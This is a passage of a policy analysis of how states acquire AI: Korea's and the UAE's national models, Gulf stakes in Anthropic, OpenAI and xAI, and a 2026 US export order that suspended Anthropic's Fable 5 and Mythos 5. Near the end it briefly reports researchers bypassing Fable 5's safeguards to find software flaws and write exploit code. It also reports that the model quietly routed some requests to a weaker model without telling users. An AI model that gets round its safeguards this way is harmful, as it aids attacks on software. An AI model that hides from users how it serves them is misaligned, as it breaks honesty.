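Here x is spending on models and a is how well the country turns that spending into ability. D and C are its capacity in data and in compute, each between 0 and 1, and θ is how strongly the two reinforce each other. Because the formula multiplies D by C, a shortage of either one reduces the gain from the other. With θ = 1, a country with 0.9 in data and 0.1 in compute gains 0.09, while one with 0.5 in each gains 0.25 from the same total capacity. Singh and Sengupta conclude that data and compute need to grow together. That fits Humain, which has approval for about 6% of the chips it says it will use.

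But the formula makes money look more powerful than they say it is. As x grows, the first part approaches 1 by itself, so a state with no chips could reach full control just by spending more on models. Yet they write that control is hard to achieve if either data or compute lags. To express that, compute would also have to limit the effect of the spending.

### South Korea aims for the top

South Korea is a harder test of what state money can do, because its government set out to rival the best American and Chinese models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build models from scratch (The Korea Times, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, 2025). The models had to reach at least 95% of the performance of the most advanced systems released in the previous six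 months, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*.

The Korean government set aside around 200 billion won ($136 million) for this (The Korea Times, 2025). The UAE's reported AI investment is about a thousand times larger. The comparison somewhat understates Korean spending, since the companies also spent their own money. SK Telecom, for instance, obtained its own chips.

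SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) discloses an unusual amount about how the company used its four months. A.X K1 has 519 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active at a time. The engineers planned to use 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 75 days, which at the speed they expected would give about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would be about forty times as large.

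In early tests each chip managed about 95 trillion operations a second, against a planned 384 trillion. Changing how the chips divided the model between them nearly tripled the speed, and two smaller changes brought it to 302 trillion. To make up for the remaining shortfall, SK Telecom increased the number of chips to 1,536, and pretraining took about 73 days. The company could add 512 chips within days of starting, but it had to work out for itself how to make them run well on its cloud network.

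That is at most 2.7 million chip-hours. Assuming an H200 rents for $2.50 an hour, the pretraining run cost less than $7 million.

SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6. A.X K1 scored highest of the three on the AIME, a mathematics competition, with 89.8 against 88.4 and 86.0. On questions about long documents it scored 36.0, while the Chinese models scored over 53. Even in Korean the results were mixed, since A.X K1 led on one broad knowledge exam but was about ten points behind on KoBALT, a test of Korean linguistics. SK Telecom attributes the gaps mainly to pretraining scale and compute.

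Its successor came out in August 2026, and SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for both.

| | A.X K1 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 519 billion | 688 billion |
| Chips for pretraining | 1,024 to 1,536 H200s | 512 B200s |
| Pretraining time | About 73 days | About 70 days |
| Training text | About 10 trillion tokens | About 8.5 trillion tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 8.3 | 27.8 |
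| Questions on long documents | 26.0 | 66.0 |

A.X K1's long-document score is ten points lower in the second report than in the first, so part of that improvement may come from a change in testing. The remaining improvement is still large for a model trained on less text and with fewer, though newer, chips. SK Telecom had learned better methods in a few months.

Compute still limited the company. It had about 16.2 trillion tokens of usable text but could train on only roughly half. It also did little reinforcement learning for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. On Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, A.X K2 scored 36.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 65.9. A.X K2 reached the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was still weak at the work that companies pay most for.

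### How the strongest Korean model lost

The ministry ran the programme as a knockout contest. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud, the latter amid allegations that it had used foreign technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). The startup Motif Technologies later took a vacant place.

In August, Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest score for any country outside the United States and China. The ministry announced the score and eliminated the model on the same day, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026). Motif had done worse on usability. The index counted for 25 points out of 100, user ratings for another 25, and expert ratings for 35. Motif's 47 earned 11.75 points (Han and Kim, 2026). LG's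 model had the lowest index score of the four but advanced (Kim, 2026).

The ministry said that Korea was catching up. On the Artificial Analysis index, its best model trailed GPT-5.2 by 19 points in January (32 to 51), and the gap to Claude Opus 5 was 16 points in August (47 to 63), according to 이 in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. Artificial Analysis revised the index between those dates, so the three-point narrowing is not much evidence either way. A score of 47 is 75% of 63, well short of the 95% target if the index is a fair measure of it.

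The 47 also belonged to the team that was leaving. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reports that the four teams averaged 9.48 of the 25 points for the index. If the ministry converted every score as it did Motif's, the average was about 38, and the three surviving teams averaged about 35. That is 28 points behind Claude Opus 5. (K2 Horizon's score comes from a later version of the index, so it says little about whether the Emirati or the Korean models are better.)

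The ministry had announced a race to the frontier, but its rules rewarded something other than frontier capability. A government that wants useful AI in offices and factories may still be right to prefer a model that people like using. Upstage, for example, has put its model into the Korean web portal Daum.

Korean officials seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry is considering a major restructuring because the gap to the frontier is significant. Kim says the government may invest trillions of won, possibly in a model led by particular companies. One trillion won is about $680 million, five times the original budget. The three remaining teams will get access to about 1,000 B200 chips, up from 768. Even if each team gets that many, that is a twentieth of the roughly 20,000 needed for a run of 10^26 operations.

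A larger model does not guarantee a better rank. LG expanded its model to 750 billion weights for the August round and still came last on the index. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of its research institute, defended the expansion in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026), saying that small models alone could not close the gap with the large technology companies and that LG had to go through this stage first. That is plausible, but it also means public money is paying for lessons the leading laboratories have already learned.

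### Switzerland and France

Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch without trying to match the frontier. The canton of Ticino then fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents without sending them to a foreign company. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates these documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

The example doesn't quite justify training from scratch, though, because Ticino could have fine-tuned Llama Scout and run it on its own machines with the same confidentiality. CNAS's comparison does not show how well a fine-tuned Scout would have done. Apertus does give Switzerland a starting model that it can rebuild if foreign companies stop giving theirs away.

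France has gone further by backing a commercial laboratory, Mistral, as part of what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a "third way" between American and Chinese technology. Governments including those of Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built on Mistral's open models. But Chavez found no new national project that started from a Mistral model between Poland's, in February 2025, and the end of that year. Mistral also relies on Nvidia for its data centres. In August 2026 the Korean ministry said that its four teams' models had all outscored the main European and Canadian ones, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. Those presumably include Mistral's, even though the company is older than the Korean programme.

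### Is national frontier training out of reach?

Woodward and Rogoyski say that only the United States and China can stay at the frontier of AI. Doing so takes billions of dollars, a sum that grows each year, along with power on the scale of a gigawatt and more researchers than most countries have or could hire. Their example of a rich state that has accepted this is Britain. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain's own documents do not claim that it is trying to reach parity.

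Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs, which came months after Woodward and Rogoyski's paper, weakens the hardware part of their argument. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One of them could have several times the chips needed for a training run of 10^26 operations, leaving some for experiments. If the sites open on time and Washington keeps allowing chip sales, Europe would have enough hardware to train a frontier-size model. It would still need the methods, and on that point Woodward and Rogoyski's argument looks stronger than before. They note that "money alone does not buy" the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how. SK Telecom's trouble with slow chips in its first weeks is a small example.

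They propose a cheaper set of purchases instead. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a state can buy enough machines to run strong open-weight or licensed models for its sensitive work. It can fine-tune models for its languages for a few million each, and train staff to test and operate them for tens of millions a year. Much defensive security work, such as sorting through system logs or deciding which flaws to patch first, does not need the best model. They add that spending extra money on basic cyber security would almost certainly protect a poor state better than spending it on training a model.

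Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) agree in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications, and warn that states may be left with expensive systems that few people use. The Brookings Institution, which published the report, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, companies that would lose customers to national systems. Brookings says that donations do not influence its findings. Korea's results give the warning some independent support.

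The best argument for a government to pay for its own model is that it could lose access to foreign ones. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide for a time, and Ryu Je-myung, the Korean vice minister, cited such export controls as a reason to build at home. Open-weight models offer some protection, but developers may stop releasing new ones, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models too. They compare the situation to satellite navigation. GPS was free and the United States was an ally, but Europe built Galileo because the United States could deny others the signal in a crisis.

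The comparison with Galileo only partly supports the case for a national model. Galileo gives its users their position whether or not GPS is working, and its satellites do not have to be the best in the world to do that. An AI model that is good enough to translate, search records or write routine software is useful in the same way. But a model goes out of date much faster than a satellite, and one that has to find flaws in an enemy's software may be useless if the enemy's model is a generation ahead.

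For most governments today, fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model gives a better result for less money than training one from scratch. Training from scratch is worth paying for mainly as insurance and as practice.

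## Buying shares in the leading laboratories

Abu Dhabi's own K2 Horizon is well behind the frontier, but the emirate owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through MGX. MGX invested in all three in the first five months of 2026, NDTV (2026) reported. Other Gulf investors have also invested, according to Semafor and The National. The sums for 2026 are totals for each funding round, and MGX supplied only part of each.

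| Investor | Laboratory | Known purchases |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round in January 2026 |
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, joined a $65 billion round in May, bought more at the November listing |
| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic, xAI | Held shares in both by June 2026 |
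| Abu Dhabi Investment Council | Anthropic | Held shares by November 2026 |
| Humain, of Saudi Arabia | xAI | Held shares by June 2026 |
| Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai developer DAMAC | Anthropic | Bought $50 million of shares in 2024 |

In July 2026 MGX closed a $49 billion fund for AI investments, above its target of $45 billion. Some of the money came from outside Abu Dhabi, from other sovereign wealth funds in the region and from investors in Asia, Europe and North America. Those investors expect a return, which makes it harder for MGX to overpay for shares to win a laboratory's goodwill. MGX plans to spend only about $10 billion a year on data centres, chips and laboratories combined.

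### What comes with a share

Anthropic plans no dividends, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus. For now, shareholders can therefore make money only by selling their shares at a higher price. Some shares also carry votes. Large private investors often negotiate for more, such as a board seat or regular financial reports, and Anthropic has an unpublished agreement with its investors.

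Buying shares in a laboratory does not give the buyer its weights, its research staff or a right to use its unreleased models. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, worth about $260 billion to $290 billion at the prices the company was considering before it listed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. They also sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). The computing and resale deals rest on commercial contracts, which a fund would not get by buying the same number of shares on the stock exchange.

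Investing in a laboratory can still make it easier to get a contract with it. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first bought Anthropic shares in 2025 and formed a partnership with the company in August 2026 to build data centres, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). It is hard to know whether the shares helped GIC get the partnership, because a laboratory short of computing power would want a rich builder of data centres anyway.

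### Money without control

Anthropic has split ownership from control by creating five classes of shares. It sets these out on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, investors and the public | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None | Yes |
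| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote | No |
| E | Other employees | On a few matters only | No |

The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust's directors outnumber the others, so investors could not take over the board even if they won every seat open to them. Investors also could not win those seats without the founders' support, because the founders' single Class F share always outweighs everyone else's votes on them.

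Based on the published figures, a fund that bought 5% of the company as Class A shares would get at most 4.4% of the votes. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 14.7% of the company and 33.9% of Class N, so there are about 13.1 billion shares in total, of which about 5.7 billion are Class N and 7.4 billion are Class A. The fund's shares, about 650 million, would be 8.8% of Class A, which has at most 49.9% of the votes. Even an investor who bought every Class A share, for about $720 billion at the first day's closing price, would have fewer votes than the founders, who would hold at least 50.1%.

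If the founders disagree with one another, their Class F share votes in the same proportions as everybody else's, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). They would then lose their advantage, and the fund's 8.8% of Class A would count in full. There are other ways around the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, presumes that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust, though the agreement governing it is not public.

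Outside investors used to have more power. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares, the kind private investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions, which were listed in a secret agreement. Anthropic later removed the clause. Spark Capital, whose first investment was $75 million in 2023, is the only venture firm known to have had a board seat. MGX has since helped lead a $30 billion round but has no reported seat.

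The founders' control also grew as the listing approached. Legal 500 compared the seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no founder share. Anthropic added it later, with no expiry date. After most of the founders have gone, the board will split into three groups elected in different years. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that this is a traditional defence against takeovers. Buyers accepted these terms and paid more than Anthropic had planned to ask.

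The other two laboratories have their own barriers. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Elon Musk controls xAI. A month after MGX joined the January round, he merged the laboratory into SpaceX, so its new investors came to own part of a rocket company.

American law gives a foreign state a further reason to accept shares without influence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security, and the president can block a deal. Since 2018 CFIUS has also been able to review some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology, which very probably include frontier laboratories. These are investments that give the investor a board seat or observer, access to technical information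 that is not public, or a say in decisions about the technology. Passive investments usually fall outside these rules. A Gulf fund that seeks influence or access of this kind is therefore more likely to have its purchase delayed or blocked.

### The price of five per cent

Shares are for sale in almost any quantity, so a large enough fund could in theory own a big part of a laboratory, but the price of a stake has risen faster than the funds have grown. The table compares the cost of 5% of Anthropic at different dates with MGX's entire $49 billion fund.

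| Date | Company's value | Cost of 5% | Share of MGX's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 funding round | $5 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.5% |
| 2025, when the investment firm Iconiq first bought | $183 billion | $9.2 billion | 19% |
| May 2026 funding round | $965 billion | $48 billion | 98% |
| November 2026, at the offering price | $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | 153% |
| First day's close, existing shares only | $1.3 trillion | $65 billion | 133% |
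| First day's close, all promised shares included | $1.8 trillion | $90 billion | 184% |

The last two rows come from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The larger figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive later. The $1.5 trillion in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) must also be fully diluted, because the rise from the offering price of $83 to the closing price of $97.17 is about the same in proportion as the rise from $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Private rounds normally quote fully diluted values as well, so May's $48 billion should be compared with $90 billion, nearly double after six months, or with about $82 billion after the next day's fall in the share price.

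Anthropic created about 1.3 billion new shares, roughly a tenth of the new total, for the listing and a private sale to seven technology companies. A 5% holder who bought none of them would have seen their stake fall to about 4.5%. Keeping 5% would have cost more than $5 billion, half of what MGX planned to spend in a year.

No Gulf investor appears to have reached 5% before the listing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, are the only significant shareholders Anthropic disclosed, and that the prospectus names investors below 5% only if they are selling shares in the offering. MGX must nevertheless have held at least 1.5% of Anthropic at the first day's close, because a paper gain of $20 billion means that its shares were worth more than that. GIC owns about 1% after investing more than $4.5 billion. The threshold applies to each holder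 separately, so MGX, QIA and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council could together own more than 5% without being named in the prospectus.

Sajwani did better than any fund by buying early. He bought $50 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and told Gulf News that they are now worth about $3 billion, sixty times what he paid (*How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*).

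### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic's best-known refusal of an investor came during the sale of FTX's shares in the company. In 2024, as bankers looked for buyers, Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia, and its executives cited national security, according to Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), a copy of a CNBC report. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* explains that the founders took no part in running the sale but could reject buyers. Semafor describes the refusal as covering the whole region, but Sajwani's purchase in the same year suggests that it was narrower, or at least that a private buyer from Dubai worried Anthropic less than the Saudi state did.

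Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian governments do not overpower them. In July 2025 he told staff in an internal message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar after all, though it would "enrich dictators". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes it. Amodei called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on" and said he was "not thrilled" about the decision.

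His two positions are compatible if a government gets only money from its shares. Enriching a government is a moral drawback, but it doesn't let that government set the terms for AI. The positions conflict if a government can use its money to influence the laboratory, and Anthropic's share classes limit only formal influence.

The listing has since made much of the question moot, because the company cannot choose who buys its Class A shares on the Nasdaq as it could in a private sale. A Saudi fund that Anthropic turned away in 2024 could buy the shares through a broker, in quantities too small to attract a national security review.

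### Whether laboratories need their investors

Investors may gain influence over a laboratory because it needs their money to pay for computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the November sales raised around $105 billion more. Together these cover a little under a third of the commitments, and the rest has to come from customers or further fundraising. An investor who may join later rounds can offer money the company needs, and no share class can remove the influence this gives them. Executives might avoid offending such an investor without receiving a request, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. Dahl's critics accused him of missing this kind of power.

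Anthropic's recent finances weaken this argument. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's cash alone equalled 80% of all the money it had ever raised. Mowshowitz calculates that the business took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. In November the company sold more shares than planned, at $83 each, above its target of $70 to $78. The listing and private sale together raised more than twice the value of MGX's fund. If MGX had not invested, Anthropic could probably have replaced its money within days. The money was still useful, because a company that wants to sign compute contracts worth hundreds of billions has to convince suppliers that it can pay.

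OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic to pressure from investors. Its losses deepened in the second quarter while Anthropic made a small operating profit, and OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. If UAE funds put in the full $10 billion they have discussed, they would supply a third of OpenAI's current round. An investor supplying that much of a round can usually bargain over the price and terms, and its withdrawal would worry the others.

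OpenAI also offers the clearest examples of investors affecting a laboratory's conduct. In 2025 Japan's SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, and stated in its filing that the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. Its management already wanted the change, so SoftBank's condition may have mattered mainly by setting a deadline and giving OpenAI an argument to use with regulators and critics.

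Microsoft had more influence, and not only because of its money. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft had no vote on the board. It offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow, most of the staff threatened to go, and within five days Altman had his job back. Microsoft also obtained access to OpenAI's intellectual property through contracts that accompanied its investment, when OpenAI depended on it for computing power.

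A Gulf fund could copy the contract more easily than the job offer, because it has no laboratory of its own where several hundred American researchers would want to work. The best time to get similar terms was probably when the laboratories were small and short of money, but Abu Dhabi launched MGX only in 2024. By then Anthropic had given its investor board seat to a venture firm that had invested $75 million.

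## Renting finished models

Although Abu Dhabi owns shares in OpenAI, its ministries and companies still have to become customers to use OpenAI's models, and they get much the same thing as far poorer buyers. A small firm can open an account in minutes and pay by the month or by the token, while a large organisation negotiates a contract. Both usually get the newest public model on the day it comes out.

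Renting is cheap because the laboratory spreads the cost of training over all its customers. Mozilla found that output as good as GPT-4's cost $0.40 per million tokens. At that price, a ministry could run a million pages of 700 tokens each through a model for $280. The strongest models cost more, but the buyer still needs no cluster or researchers.

Abu Dhabi began renting models early. In 2023, G42 agreed to bring OpenAI's models to finance, energy and healthcare in the region, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI partners with Abu Dhabi's G42*. That November, ADNOC, the emirate's state oil company, gave its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to WAM's *ADNOC, Masdar, XRG, Microsoft to advance AI for energy, energy for AI* (2025). ADNOC has since rolled out ChatGPT Enterprise to more than 40,000 employees and reports that over 97% have adopted it.

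### Four agreements with OpenAI

The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026) describes four agreements that Abu Dhabi bodies signed with OpenAI on 2 November 2026. ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform that coordinates AI agents. The emirate's government is converting some of its regulations, starting with food imports, into a form that models can read, so that AI can check routine permit applications before officials decide on them. Mubadala will use the models to analyse investments. G42's subsidiary Inception42 signed a five-year agreement to spread OpenAI's technology through government, business and education.

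ADNOC will first use the platform to plan its oil fields. Its engineers now study the rock, the equipment and the economics one after another, and the company expects the new system to combine these studies and prepare a plan in hours instead of months, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*. It also expects other agents to forecast prices and margins continuously to value oil still underground. ADNOC has no results to show yet.

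The models will run on G42's computers inside the UAE, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026). Stargate UAE had no operating computing capacity three weeks after the signing, so the first work presumably runs on other machines.

Running the models locally lets ADNOC keep its data on thousands of wells in the country, where foreign courts have more trouble reaching it, and the service does not depend on a cable to another continent. G42 also gets practice in operating frontier models. But nothing in the announcements indicates that ADNOC or G42 gets a copy of the weights to run as it pleases, and OpenAI can still change or withdraw the model. Hosting the models locally also puts the computers within range of Iranian missiles.

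### Eighteen days in June

Five months before the signing, Anthropic's customers had learned how quickly they could lose access to a rented model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

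On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone but left its other models on, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

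| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Any customer | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Any customer, worldwide | The approved American organisations, with others under discussion |

Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) attributes the figure of 100 to an anonymous source. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models.

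Fable 5 came back with tighter limits. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had alarmed officials. It stops that technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic admits that it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and some of its compute to test them.

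### Legal grounds

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a published rule or a comment period. It had already used such letters to block chip sales to China. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

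Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the second ground some factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that ground against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, treated remote use of software as outside its control if no code or technology was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, but the department has since withdrawn the requirement, so the courts may never settle the question.

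Local servers would not have protected Abu Dhabi, because the order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export law fits a model's weights better than its answers. He points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the weights of a model sold through an API never leave the company's servers. If those servers are in Abu Dhabi, however, the weights have gone abroad. Local hosting may therefore keep the customer's data at home but give Washington a firmer legal claim over the model.

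### What set it off

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, every one it tried could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

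David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a much graver account. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. According to another report, based on one source, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

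The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and its head, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new order. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking skills. Anthropic's tests are the most detailed published evidence, though the company had an obvious interest in the result. A foreign customer could prepare for a rule about dangerous capabilities, but it has no way to prepare for a quarrel between its supplier and the president.

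### The allies' response

The order made no exception for allies. Four weeks later the United States moved the UAE into the export group that includes many of the closest US partners, but Fable 5 had stopped running in Britain and France even though both belonged to that group.

Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight" (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). Even the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders demanded his access to Claude back. The leaders of the G7, seven wealthy democracies, met in the French resort of Evian from 15 to 17 June. President Macron called the ban "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported, and promised more money for French AI. He also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if it might stop working at any moment.

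The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would exempt chosen countries or companies from the ban, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). The scheme does not seem to have given allies a firm right to the strongest models. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was still arguing that Australia and other close intelligence partners should have priority. Anthropic was then limiting Mythos largely to banks, big technology companies and cloud providers, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

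### What a contract can cover

No contract can oblige a supplier to break its own country's law, but most standard terms protect the supplier well beyond that. They often treat a government order as force majeure, an event beyond a party's control that excuses it from performing, while the customer usually still has to pay. Many also let the supplier suspend the service where the law requires, or end the contract at any time. Solicitors Journal (2026) reports these findings from a Queen Mary University of London study of the main AI vendors' terms.

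A large customer can negotiate for better terms, such as notice, a duty to restore service quickly, the right to leave without penalty, and a lower price if the supplier substitutes a weaker model. It can also make the supplier responsible for obtaining export licences. These terms limit the financial loss, but the customer still goes without the model.

Buying through a cloud platform does not protect a customer from an order against the model's maker. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies using Fable 5 through the large platforms lost it at the same moment as Anthropic's direct customers, because the order applied to Anthropic. Using several makers is safer, but ADNOC's two suppliers, OpenAI and Microsoft, are both American, so one decision in Washington could stop both.

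Suppliers also decide what customers may do with a model. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Fable 5's documentation, the model would quietly pass some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. Anthropic apologised for hiding this from users. The restriction affects one of the most valuable uses for Abu Dhabi, which wants to build better models of its own.

Some military suppliers offer firmer terms. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, said in October that neither the company nor the US government could switch off the battlefield software Palantir sold to NATO, because customers run it themselves (The Vanguard USA, *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch*, 2026). Germany and France have still declined the software for their own forces. OpenAI would have to hand over its model weights to make the same promise.

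### Encryption and satellites

In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The policy failed because programmers could copy the code for almost nothing, and the government had removed most of the controls by 2000. The best-known encryption program, PGP, spread around the world while the authorities investigated its author.

A rented model is much easier to withhold than a program because the customer never has a copy, and running a frontier model takes data-centre hardware. The encryption precedent fits open-weight models better. If these models keep reaching the level of closed models several months later, a ban on foreign customers delays buyers' access to that level, and buyers care about how long the delay lasts.

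Satellite navigation is the better guide to how allies react. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. Fear of losing the signal led Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because the supplier is a private company with duties to its shareholders as well as its government.

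Copying Galileo would cost far more this time, and although Europe fears being denied access, it has not yet agreed to spend much to prevent that. Just before the shutdown, the European Commission proposed measures to attract €422 billion ($490 billion) for chips, data centres, cloud services and AI over a decade, at least five times what all three satellite systems cost. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Under the proposal, only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strict European standard.

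### Models for chosen customers

Buyers with large and small budgets get the same models only when those models are on general sale. On 26 June, the day some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with officials. OpenAI called the arrangement short-term. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted the government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

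Money does not get a buyer onto such a list. In June an American water utility could have qualified for Mythos 5 as an operator of critical infrastructure, while a foreign sovereign wealth fund with hundreds of billions of dollars could not. A customer left off the GPT-5.6 list had to wait weeks, but one left off the Mythos list could wait much longer.

China could apply the same kind of control to its own companies. In 2023 it published rules for releasing models, and it would need to add little to them to control which foreigners may receive one, according to Compliance Week. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might act if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A buyer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them but might not get the next version.

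### When renting is enough

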